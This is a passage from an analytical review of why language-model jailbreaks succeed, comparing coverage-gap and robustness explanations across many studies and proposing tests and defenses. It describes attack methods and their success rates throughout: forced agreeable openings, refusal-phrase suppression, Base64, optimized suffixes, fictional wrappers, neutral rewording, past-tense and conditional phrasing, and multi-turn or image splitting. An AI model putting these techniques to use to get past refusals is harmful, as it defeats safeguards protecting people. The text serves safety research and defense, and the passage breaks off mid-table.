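Suppose n is 101, a is 0 and ε is 0.2, so that Φ(2) is about 0.977. If γ is 1, meaning that training has not concentrated the model there at all, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 97.7%. If γ is 50, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which rules nothing out. Safety training is meant to raise γ, so the paper's word "unpreventable" is stronger than its theorem supports. Su and colleagues reply that harmful answers can be worded in so many ways that no set of safe answers written by people could match them, which keeps the safe region small. That is plausible, but it is a claim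 about actual training that they do not prove.

The theorem also doesn't explain why rewording moves the output, because it assumes ε. The cause could be a gap in what safety training covers or the general sensitivity of neural networks. Su and colleagues adapted their proof from work on adversarial robustness, but it is consistent with either explanation.

Su and colleagues propose changing the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during preference learning. On a harmful prompt, the earlier version still gives harmful answers some probability, so the penalty pulls the new model back toward them. The proposal keeps the prompt x for the model in training but gives the frozen earlier version a safer prompt, xₛ, such as the same request with an instruction to follow ethical standards. In the DPO formula given earlier, π₀(c|x) becomes π₀(c|xₛ), and the term for the rejected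 answer changes in the same way.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this lowered the average attack success rate across ten attacks and the plain requests from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0%. On 100 requests from another set, AdvBench, the average fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The model's helpfulness score dropped slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. These are modest gains on a weakly protected model. Even after the change, 23.5% of the HarmBench requests succeeded without a jailbreak.

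### When the model may recognize the harm

The penalty that Su and colleagues modify is an example of competing objectives, the other cause of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues describe. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions and stay close to its pretrained version. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with these other objectives.

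In one attack, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable sentence. This worked 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the required opening was only "Hello!" In another, they told it not to use the usual phrases of a refusal. This worked 25% of the time, and never when they reversed the rules.

The coverage explanation fits this kind of attack poorly. The harmful request is still in plain English, and GPT-4 refused the same words 94% of the time when they stood alone, so both the topic and the wording are familiar to the model. The combination of the request and the added instruction could be called a gap in safety training, and more examples of it might well help. But those examples would teach the model which of its goals comes first, and it may have recognized the harm without them.

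Robustness isn't a good fit either. The attacker doesn't need to search for an odd input near a safe one, and a model that follows the instruction is doing what part of its training rewards. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which draw out abilities a model already has, from adversarial examples, which cause it to make errors. A developer could train against the worst jailbreak prompt, much as in the min-max formula, but the goals would still conflict.

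A small piece of evidence suggests that a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests while recognizing harm about as well as before. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether pictures paired with malicious questions were harmful, and separately measured how often it refused to answer. Mildly distorting the pictures hardly changed the accuracy of its judgments, which went from 38.8% to 37.6%, but refusals fell from 84.1% to 73.5%. If distortion had worked by hiding the harm, accuracy should have fallen by more. However, the model was right less than 40% of the time even on clear pictures, so its judgments are a poor guide to what it recognizes.

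### A taxonomy with three causes

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both of Wei and colleagues' causes and adds a third, lack of robustness. It describes the pretraining data as a large region that contains two smaller ones, the helpful and harmful examples used in preference learning. Mismatched generalization happens in the parts of the large region that these examples don't reach. Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful regions overlap. Lack of robustness occurs where examples inside the harmful region are too sparse.

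They then sort published attacks by cause. They attribute ciphers and rare languages to mismatched generalization, role-play and persuasion to competing objectives, and optimized suffixes to lack of robustness. Ten methods combine causes, and two of these use all three. Sorting them this way helps developers because a defense against one cause may do nothing about the others.

These categories can overlap. If robustness fails because training examples are sparse, that is also a coverage problem, in a region with few examples instead of none. But that explanation doesn't fit well with the image classifiers in the previous section, which failed on images almost identical to ones they labeled correctly. Peláez-González and colleagues explain the attacks themselves differently, saying that networks learn rules that fit accidents of the training data and so react to tiny changes.

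The trick of getting the model to start its answer agreeably appears under all three causes. Wei and colleagues classify an instruction to do so as competing objectives. In the taxonomy, writing those first words directly into the model's answer is mismatched generalization, and using GCG to search for a suffix that produces them is lack of robustness. The labels partly describe the attacker's method, and the weakness in the model may be the same each time.

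### The relabeling objection

The main objection to the coverage explanation is that whenever a jailbreak works, someone can say afterwards that safety training must not have covered it. For example, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combined jailbreak techniques worked better than single ones. They took this as support for mismatched generalization, though they did not measure what the model's safety training contained.

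In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show how general the problem is by adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green when examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone isn't enough to decide which word to use in predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout training, the developer's examples fit "saferous" just as well as "safe". They write that most jailbreaks can be seen as introducing such a condition. In the sailor's scene, E might be "the request is not part of a story".

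Safety training data alone can't determine whether a model will refuse a prompt the data doesn't cover. Suppose a model must either refuse or answer each of ten possible prompts, and safety training settles seven. Then 2³ = 8 rules match the training on those seven prompts and differ on the other three. For each of the three, four rules lead to a refusal and four to an answer. Whether the model refuses a new prompt depends on which rules its training tends to produce, and that can't be learned from a list of the prompts the data left out.

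The coverage explanation avoids the objection only if E is specified before anyone runs the attack and the guess could be wrong. For the models of 2023, a natural guess was "the request is in ordinary text." That guess was mostly wrong, because the models usually refused encoded requests when they could answer in plain text.

The coverage explanation also predicts that an attack's success should rise and then fall as the request is changed more, because moving a request away from the safety data helps only while the model still understands it. Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern in three models and then checked it on GPT-5. As they distorted pictures more, GPT-5's refusals fell steadily from 97.7% to 85.2%. The average harmfulness of its answers rose from 1.45 to 2.24 at the mildest distortion, then fell to 1.73 at the strongest. In open models that rarely refused to begin with, distortion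 mostly just made the attack less effective. The coverage explanation predicts all of these results, but Zhou and colleagues warn that they don't establish the cause. Refusal may depend on finer distinctions than understanding does and so fail first under any disturbance, which the robustness explanation would also predict.

If the coverage explanation is right, training on more varied attacks should also protect a model against held-out attacks. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that training on a single attack carried over poorly to others, while training on a mixture raised safety scores on a separate set of harmful requests from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99. But for the unfinished prompts described earlier, training on three kinds reduced safety on most of the others. To account for both results, the coverage explanation must specify in advance how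 different two forms of attack can be before training on one stops helping with the other.

Finally, if jailbreaks depend only on what the safety data leaves out, models with different safety data should have different weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), measuring how similarly each pair represented 10,000 harmless prompts. Among the most similar pairs, strong jailbreaks for one model always carried over well to the other. The researchers then trained three student models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. The only other training data was the students' own refusals, included to preserve their safety training. After this training, jailbreaks built on the students worked better on the models the students had imitated.

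Those harmless answers contained no examples of what the imitated models refuse, so missing safety data alone gives no reason to expect this result. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent their inputs. Someone who defines coverage by internal representations could accept the result and still call the flaw a gap in coverage. To do more than rename the flaw, they would have to measure the representations first and then predict which attacks will succeed.

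## Tests that could tell the two explanations apart

The AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau's short post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* sorts attacks by what they exploit. Cognition attacks exploit the model's own circuitry. A capable model has many generally useful mechanisms, and prompts can vary in so many ways that an attacker can find one that makes these mechanisms combine badly. Generalization attacks exploit what training left unspecified. For example, a developer who trains the paper-boat model only on ordinary questions hasn't settled what it should do when a user says that a kidnapper will kill them unless they learn to fold a paper boat. Attackers may find either kind, whether they have the weights or can only send prompts.

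Pfau expects more ordinary training data to steadily reduce generalization attacks, but is less sure about its effect on cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering prompts before the model reads them should stop many cognition attacks, but Pfau doesn't expect it to help against generalization attacks. Rewording would destroy a gibberish suffix, for example, but leave the kidnapper in the story.

Cognition attacks roughly match the robustness explanation, and generalization attacks match the coverage explanation. However, Pfau counts Base64 as a cognition attack, while Wei and colleagues use it as their main example of a coverage gap. A program that decodes Base64 into plain English would probably stop the attack, but that wouldn't show who is right. The program could work by removing an input that the model processes badly or by putting the request into a form that safety training covers.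 Telling the explanations apart requires tests for which they predict different results.

### What each explanation predicts

If the problem is coverage, the model fails on a whole form of request, such as harmful requests written as stories. Anyone who uses that form should often succeed without searching for special wording, and a few typos shouldn't matter because they don't change the form. Training the model to refuse these stories should then stop most of them from working, including new ones, and perhaps similar forms such as plays.

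If jailbreaks are a robustness failure, the prompts that break the model are scattered among prompts it handles well. Someone who isn't searching for these prompts will rarely write one, but a search will find some. Training the model on those leaves the others for the next search to find.

| Test | Prediction if the problem is coverage | Prediction if the problem is robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a request but keep its meaning | Unfamiliar wordings often work at the first try | Few wordings work unless the attacker searches for them |
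| Change a few characters of a working attack | The attack usually still works | The attack usually fails |
| Measure internal harmfulness on matched plain and wrapped prompts | It is low on wrapped prompts, and training on similar prompts raises it for new ones too | It can be just as low, and after training a new search finds other prompts where it is low |
| Train on some attack families and test on held-out ones | Held-out attacks work less often as training includes more families | Held-out attacks work about as often as before, unless they closely resemble the training attacks |
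| Widen training, then search with growing budgets | The search becomes much more expensive | The search still succeeds at little extra cost |

These predictions assume that jailbreaks have only one of the two causes. A real model could have both problems, and every test has confounds that can produce the predicted result even if the explanation is wrong.

### Changing the words

Researchers test the effect of rewording by rephrasing requests that a model refuses and counting how many now succeed. Golchin and Wetter (2026) did this in *Intent Laundering* by removing the alarming words from standard test requests, and success rates rose steeply.

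Their method makes two changes at once, though. It replaces alarming expressions with neutral ones, and it moves real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as the world of a game. In the paper-boat example, the request might be reworded as how to crease a sheet so that it floats, and the invented setting might have elves folding the boat. The elves are a wrapper much like the old sailor, so the model may be reacting to the fiction and not to the removal of the alarming words. Researchers could find out by testing each change separately.

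Golchin and Wetter also describe a version in which the rewriting model sees its failed attempts and tries again. This turns the rewording into a search, so its success fits the robustness explanation as well as it fits the coverage explanation. Only the first attempts are a fair test of coverage, and only if nobody chose the rewriting instructions by trying many and keeping the ones that worked.

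Rewording a request can also change its meaning. People might ask how to make a sheet of paper float for reasons unrelated to boats, and a sensible developer might want the model to answer them. The judge therefore has to check that the answer would serve the original request, and the researchers have to check that the new wording still deserves a refusal.

Changing a few characters at random is a much smaller disturbance. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defense that sends several randomly altered copies of each prompt to the model and follows the majority of the results. The defense relies on such changes breaking optimized suffixes, and they broke most of the suffixes in the paper's tests. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) states this assumption formally. A suffix S is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails for every suffix S′ that differs from S in at least k characters.

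Suppose a suffix has 100 characters and fails once five or more of them change. If the defense changes each character with 10% probability, the chance that four or fewer change is about 2%, so the attack almost always fails. But the definition is too strict for real models if taken literally, because "every suffix S′" includes any other suffix that works. Researchers can instead estimate how often random changes break the attack.

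An attack may be fragile only because the search stopped at its first success, which is often a suffix that barely works. The attacker can instead search for a suffix that works on many altered copies of the prompt at once. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which tests a defense against 23 kinds of prompt, gives this kind of renewed search as the reason suffixes from random search remained dangerous. A fair test would therefore use the sturdiest suffix the attacker can find.

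Small changes can also break an attack that relies on a gap in coverage. In Base64, each letter of the original text depends on two encoded characters. Changing 10% of the encoded characters can therefore garble up to 19% of the letters (1 − 0.9²), and the attack may fail because the model can't read the request. To rule this out, researchers can make the same changes to harmless Base64 requests and check that the model still answers them.

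### Measuring harmfulness inside the model

Comparing internal harmfulness on plain and wrapped prompts requires four groups: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the wrapper. Suppose plain harmful requests score 5 on the harmfulness direction and plain harmless ones score 1. In the sailor's scene they score 2 and −2, so the difference is still 4. In a code format both score 1, so the difference is gone. A researcher who measured only harmful requests would see a large drop in both cases and could easily treat them as the same. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) makes similar controlled comparisons of three parts of a wrapper: the persona, the scenario and the instructions added at the end.

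The harmfulness score also has to track harmfulness rather than phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were nearly perfect on familiar data but failed badly on new datasets, apparently because they had learned typical phrasings and trigger words. If a probe responds to phrasing, any wrapper that changes the phrasing will lower its score, whether or not the model recognizes the harm. As one control, they replaced the harmful part of a request with something harmless and kept the rest of the sentence the same, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A good harmfulness measure should drop sharply after this replacement.

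Sometimes the harmfulness score stays high and the model still complies. This is evidence against a gap in what the model recognizes, but it doesn't rule out a robustness failure, because an attack may act directly on refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model along the refusal direction can make it refuse without changing its judgment of harm. A high score with no refusal is also consistent with competing objectives.

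A low score is harder to interpret because it fits both explanations equally well. Safety training may never have covered stories, so the model places the sailor's scene among harmless prompts. Or the model may place most stories correctly, and an attacker has found one that crosses the boundary between harmful and harmless. The hidden states of that one prompt could be identical in both cases. Testing the wrapper on many requests doesn't settle the question either, because a search can find a single wrapper that pushes nearly every request across the boundary.

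*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports low harmfulness scores on successful prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until a version works. Both explanations predict this result. The coverage explanation predicts low scores because the prompts have unusual wordings, and the robustness explanation predicts them because the attack searched for prompts that work.

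Only further training can tell the two explanations apart here. Researchers would train the model on some of the low-scoring prompts, then test it on new prompts of the same form and search again for prompts that score low. If the new prompts score high and the search finds few exceptions, the original safety training had a gap in coverage, and the further training closed it. If the search soon finds more low-scoring prompts of the same form, the model lacked robustness.

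Chua and colleagues did part of this when they trained their models further, which moved persona and PAIR prompts back among the harmful ones. But their method directly rewards the model for moving harmful prompts further along the harmfulness and refusal directions, so we should expect some movement. Whether the gap has closed depends on where prompts from a new search fall along those directions.

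### Training on more kinds of attack

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats limited generalization and adversarial optimization as separate categories of jailbreak, and asks whether protecting a model against one also protects it against the other. To find out, researchers can train a model on some attack families and test it on the rest.

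The result depends heavily on which attacks researchers hold out of training. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping with a single kind of weapon. This design is useful because it holds the topic fixed, so any remaining weakness must come from the form of the request or from search. Training on existing jailbreaks also protected their model against PAIR, which did not surprise them because PAIR's prompts resemble the ones in training. Researchers should therefore measure how similar the held-out attacks are to the training attacks before they see the results.

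*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that attack success rates also vary substantially with settings such as the number of conversation rounds or worked examples. If researchers hold an attack family out of training but test it only at a weak setting, the model will seem to have generalized when the attack was just weak. They can avoid this mistake by running each held-out family at many settings, before and after training, and reporting the full range of success rates.

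Another problem is that training on more families usually means training on more examples, so the model may become readier to refuse without learning anything about new forms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that rejected attacks about as well when its harmful training examples were all plain requests as when they came from three families. A proper comparison needs a control model trained on the same number of plain harmful requests. The test also needs harmless requests in the same wrappers, because a model that refuses every story will pass a test made only of harmful stories.

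Training against one attack can give some protection against new ones even if the robustness explanation is right. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models, mostly classifiers, against one suffix attack and found that they also resisted a weaker one. The two attacks search among much the same inputs, so this is little evidence about whether protection would extend to jailbreaks that use stories or ciphers. Even when more varied training data clearly helps in one test, it may not help in others. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), models that screen for unsafe behavior did better on some new datasets, but not others, after training on more diverse data.

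### Searching after training

The last test is to widen the safety training and then run an adaptive attack instead of a fixed list of prompts. Nasr and colleagues cite image classifiers as a warning, because training them on a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adapted. Training with Mądry's formula, which searches for new attacks as it goes, did work. If language models behave the same way, adding families of ready-made jailbreaks will do little to stop an adaptive attacker.

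Researchers should repeat the search with increasing budgets, because how quickly the success rate rises is more informative than its final value. Budgets also need a common unit, since a step of GCG and a rewrite by a language model take very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on a single scale of computation for this reason.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can limit a search for jailbreaks to forms of request that appear in the training data. An unrestricted search may succeed by finding a form that training never covered, or fail only because the search is weak. After training a model on many stories, for example, researchers would let the attacker search only among stories. The coverage explanation predicts that this search will rarely succeed, while the robustness explanation predicts that it will succeed about as easily as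 a search among all prompts.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A developer trains four versions of the paper-boat model on the same number of examples, drawn from zero, two, four or eight attack families. The developer then tests each version against fixed attacks from held-out families and against an adaptive search that gets 1,000 tries per request.

| Attack families in training | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
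|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of held-out attacks | 60% | 38% | 20% | 6% |
| Success of adaptive search | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 86% |

The success rate of held-out attacks falls steeply, while the success rate of attacks found by search hardly changes. The coverage explanation predicts the steep fall, since training on some forms of attack has protected the model against others, and the robustness explanation predicts that search will keep succeeding. A developer who tested only held-out attacks would think the problem was nearly solved.

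However, the search curve depends on how many tries the attacker gets. For simplicity, the example assumes that tries are independent and that each has a 2% chance of success against the version trained on no families and a 0.2% chance against the version trained on eight. With 100 tries instead of 1,000, the search success rate against the version trained on eight would fall from 86% to 18%, much closer to the held-out curve. Training on eight families raises the number of tries needed for an even chance of success from about 35 to about 350, a tenfold increase that neither curve shows by itself.

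If adding eight more families multiplied the number of tries needed by ten again, and so on, the coverage explanation would look strong, because variety alone would be driving the increase. If the number leveled off at 350 tries, more variety would no longer be helping, and the developer would have reason to search for new attacks during training instead. If the held-out curve had never fallen, the result would count against the hope that varied training generalizes, but it wouldn't establish the robustness explanation, because the held-out forms might just have been too different from the ones in training.

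### Where the predictions coincide

Even two curves that separate may come from a single weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly distorted pictures are two signs of the same underlying problem. For a linear classifier, the distance from a picture to the nearest error is

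d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the size of the random noise added to each pixel value, μ is the share of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original picture. For a small picture with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. In the networks tested, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicts. Training on noise and adversarial training each generally improved robustness to both noise and adversarial changes.

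If the training set has no noisy pictures, the same errors look like a gap in coverage when measured by their rate and like a failure of robustness when measured by their distance from the original. The formula also shows why one measure can improve much faster than the other. If training cuts the error rate μ from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance d only grows from 0.23 to 0.48. Random failures almost disappear, but a search has to go only about twice as far to find an error. Text has no comparable measure of distance, so the formula doesn't carry over directly, but a similar effect could make held-out attacks succeed less often while adaptive search keeps working.

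Work on images also suggests that the two explanations should agree for jailbreaks that are realistic inputs. Researchers call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and that robustness to those on it is closely tied to ordinary generalization. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial image task on which they could approximate training on unlimited data. An attacker could still find errors almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacker to realistic pictures, 90% of the errors disappeared. Most of the rest were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the pictures hard to classify.

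If readable stories are roughly like realistic pictures, both explanations predict that more varied training will help against them, even when a search produced the story. The predictions differ more for gibberish suffixes, which varied but readable training data might never cover. Even so, the coverage explanation might still account for an improvement there. Kindermans and Staats got a similar improvement by adding random noise to the training pictures, which could be described as either covering the unrealistic inputs or training for robustness.

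## How much refusal depends on the wording and form of a request

Researchers usually test refusals on standard sets of harmful requests such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Many of these requests contain words like "steal" or phrases like "without getting caught", which a real attacker would probably avoid. Golchin and Wetter wanted to know whether models refuse because of the harm or because of such language. For intent laundering, their method of using neutral words and an invented setting, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request. They compared average success rates for the original and rewritten requests on ten models:

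| Test set | Original requests | First rewrite | Last rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (third) |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (fifth) |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (fourth) |

The last column includes retries after failures, so it partly measures the search for a rewrite that works. But in every model, most of the rise came with the first rewrite. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 0% for the original requests to 81% for the first rewrites. Across all models and all three sets, the lowest rate for first rewrites was 70.5%. Golchin and Wetter designed the method using only AdvBench and HarmBench, so its success on StrongREJECT suggests that it doesn't depend on quirks of those two sets.

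They also found that the test sets are less varied than their size suggests. They turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical requests. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests scored at least 0.95 against another request in the set, and more than 11% scored at least 0.99. At a looser cutoff of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at that cutoff, though the math problems had only 3.5%. A model that has learned to refuse one common request therefore gets credit many times over. Duplicates don't explain the jump in the table, because Golchin and Wetter removed them first, which left 207 AdvBench requests.

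Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words account for most refusals. But moving a request into a game world can also make the answer less harmful. Instructions for folding a boat are just as useful when the characters folding it are elves. But when the request is for a hateful article about immigrants, the rewrite replaces immigrants with an invented group, and a model that agrees to write about that group may not have made a mistake. Golchin and Wetter tried to allow for this by counting an answer only if it was both unsafe and usable in the real world with reasonable adjustments. On average, at least 98% of the unsafe answers passed this second check, so either the answers were useful or the check was easy to pass.

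GPT-5.1 both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with the majority of three human experts about safety 90% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because if 88% of the sampled answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Still, judging errors can't explain the whole effect. Even if ten in every hundred answers were safe but wrongly judged unsafe, the success rate on AdvBench would be about 78%.

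Both authors work for Labelbox, a company that sells training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with free datasets. Developers have also released newer models since the study, and newer models generally resist known attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 older jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) puts the average gap between jailbreaks and plain requests at only 7.57 percentage points. These tests used other attacks, so they don't show whether intent laundering still works as well.

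### One word at a time

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured the effect of words more cleanly, by changing one at a time and leaving the setting alone. Across eight open models, adding one unrelated alarming word, such as "bomb", to the end of each of 130 harmful requests raised refusals in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. In harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Choosing synonyms in this way also made the models answer harmful requests more often.

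Models therefore react to a request's wording as well as to what it asks for. These effects are large for one word, but much smaller than the 84-point rise on AdvBench. The difference may arise because intent laundering changes many words at once, or the invented setting may account for much of it. Zhang and colleagues provide limited evidence against the second explanation. Adding hand-picked words that suggested fiction did not clearly lower refusals, although adding words that asked for a style, such as "whimsical", did. But a single word that hints at fiction changes a request much less than a whole invented setting does.

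*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found less dependence on alarming words. Kwon planned the test before seeing the results and varied harm and alarming words separately, so that some harmful requests had no alarming words and some harmless ones did. Refusals depended mainly on harm. Alarming words had a smaller effect, causing unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. If neutral wording alone could defeat refusals, this test should have shown it, so the result makes the invented setting a more likely cause of the rise in intent laundering. However, Kwon worked mostly with small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

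Some reactions to words clearly come from training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained five models on the same 256 harmful requests. Each model was assigned one word, such as "steal" or "drug", and only the answers to requests containing that word, about 51 per model, included an explicit refusal. The other answers gave only the reasons for concern. After training, each model complied less often with harmless requests that contained its word, and about as often as before with other harmless requests. Such a model might also comply with harmful requests that lack the word, but the experiment tested only harmless requests.

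### Tense and grammar

Putting a request in the past tense changes its meaning much less than moving it to a game world. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. "How do I fold a paper boat?" would become "How did people fold paper boats?" With 20 rewordings per request, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B.

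On GPT-4o, a single rewording worked 57% of the time, and 20 tries worked on 88% of requests. Most of the success therefore came without any search, as the coverage explanation predicts. The extra tries helped less than they would have if every request had a 57% chance on each independent try, in which case 20 tries would have worked on practically all of them (1 − 0.43²⁰).

A question about how people did something may be about history, so a general answer may be harmless. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%. Rewriting requests in the future tense is a useful check, because the wording is also unusual but doesn't suggest a historical question. It worked on 61% of the requests with GPT-4o, but only 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the future tense is weaker, only one of which concerns what the safety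 data covers. The data may contain more requests about the future or hypothetical events. The other possible reason is that models treat questions about the past as more innocent.

They also tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and then tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. At 2% of the training data, the success rate was 24% and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. They had no control model trained on the same number of plain refusals, so some of the drop may just reflect a greater readiness to refuse.

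Later training has not removed this weakness everywhere. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, used past-tense rewording to get past refusals in recent image generators. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested eight grammatical forms on 16 open models, with ten tries per request. The conditional, roughly "If someone wanted to fold a paper boat, how would they do it?", was the most effective form in every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over plain commands. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families the larger one had the bigger increase.

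Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause in training data. In three public datasets, the last sentence of a prompt was a command between 59% and 87% of the time, depending on the dataset and training stage. To test whether this mattered, they fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the pretrained model. One got no safety examples, one got safety examples written only as commands, and one got safety examples in mixed forms. These are some of the success rates:

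| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Question in the future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question in the past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusals learned from commands carried over well to statements, partly to the future and past tenses, and hardly at all to conditionals. Training on a mix of forms closed most of these gaps, but the share of harmful commands that succeeded rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues think this happened because the mixed data had fewer refusals of commands, while most of the ordinary training examples were still commands the model was meant to obey.

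This experiment is the strongest support for the coverage explanation among those on wording, because changing the training data changed where the model was weak. But it tested only one small model, fine-tuned on a tenth of the usual data and without preference learning. A probe also detected harm about equally well in every grammatical form, which suggests that the gap lies in when models refuse rather than in what they recognize. Ten tries at fixed wordings also don't show how well the model trained on mixed forms would resist an adversarial search.

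### The same content in a different structure

A message can be split into several turns or put in a picture without changing its words. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) uses such changes to define a standard for safety training. Suppose a rule converts each input into another that has the same meaning and is equally harmful. A model meets the standard for that rule if, whenever it responds safely to the original input, it also responds safely to the converted one. Full success would mean meeting the standard for every reasonable rule, including translation.

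One study ran matched sets of attacks on models from 2024 and earlier. Attacks in a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time on average, and the same attacks spread over several turns succeeded 24.1% of the time. The difference was larger for attacks that put text in pictures, which succeeded 16.4% of the time with one picture and 28.4% with several.

The averages understate the differences, because some attacks work only in one structure. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. Chance would produce some mismatches, but about as many should go in each direction. Models also differed in which structure was riskier. With plain pictures of text, none of the single-picture attacks and 25% of the multi-picture ones succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 72% and 30% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the attacker asked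 a preview version of GPT-4 for replies in Welsh, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in single messages and 4% of the time over several turns.

These differences fit the coverage explanation, since each developer's safety data probably leaves out different things. Nobody searched for a special wording or arrangement for each request, so rare worst-case inputs are an unlikely cause. But Broomfield and colleagues looked for attacks that people can explain and that work across many models and requests, so their study shows that such gaps exist but doesn't measure what share of all jailbreaks they account for.

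Translation had mixed effects. GPT-4o complied with 10% of the harmful requests in English, 24% in Welsh and 8% in Tamil, while two Gemini models complied with none in Welsh or Tamil. When the translated text was in pictures, attacks worked 8.58% of the time, compared with 22.35% in English. An unfamiliar form doesn't help the attacker if the model can't read it, as with Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the models understood only 2.83% of these translated pictures, compared with 44.82% of the translations in ordinary text.

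Broomfield and colleagues also built a defense on this idea. Before answering, the model rewrites the whole input as a plain English instruction. If it refuses the plain version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. They tested this on GPT-4o with the two kinds of picture attack that had worked best against it. The attacks' success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter from Nvidia, let through about as many attacks (7%) but blocked 42% of the harmless inputs.

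GPT-4o could evidently refuse most of these requests once they were in plain English. But this success, like that of a program that decodes Base64, fits both explanations, and the test used only a fixed set of attacks.

### Small edits

Small changes can make optimized suffixes fail. According to *SmoothLLM*, inserting or replacing 10% of the characters cut the success rate of GCG suffixes to below 1%. These suffixes are also very improbable as text, which makes them stand out, and they usually sit at the end of the prompt, where a defense can cut them off. Several defenses rely on one or more of these properties.

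Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, checked whether such defenses also stop fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. Five of the six defenses faced these single-message prompts:

| Defense | How it works | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33% |
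| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 15.17% |
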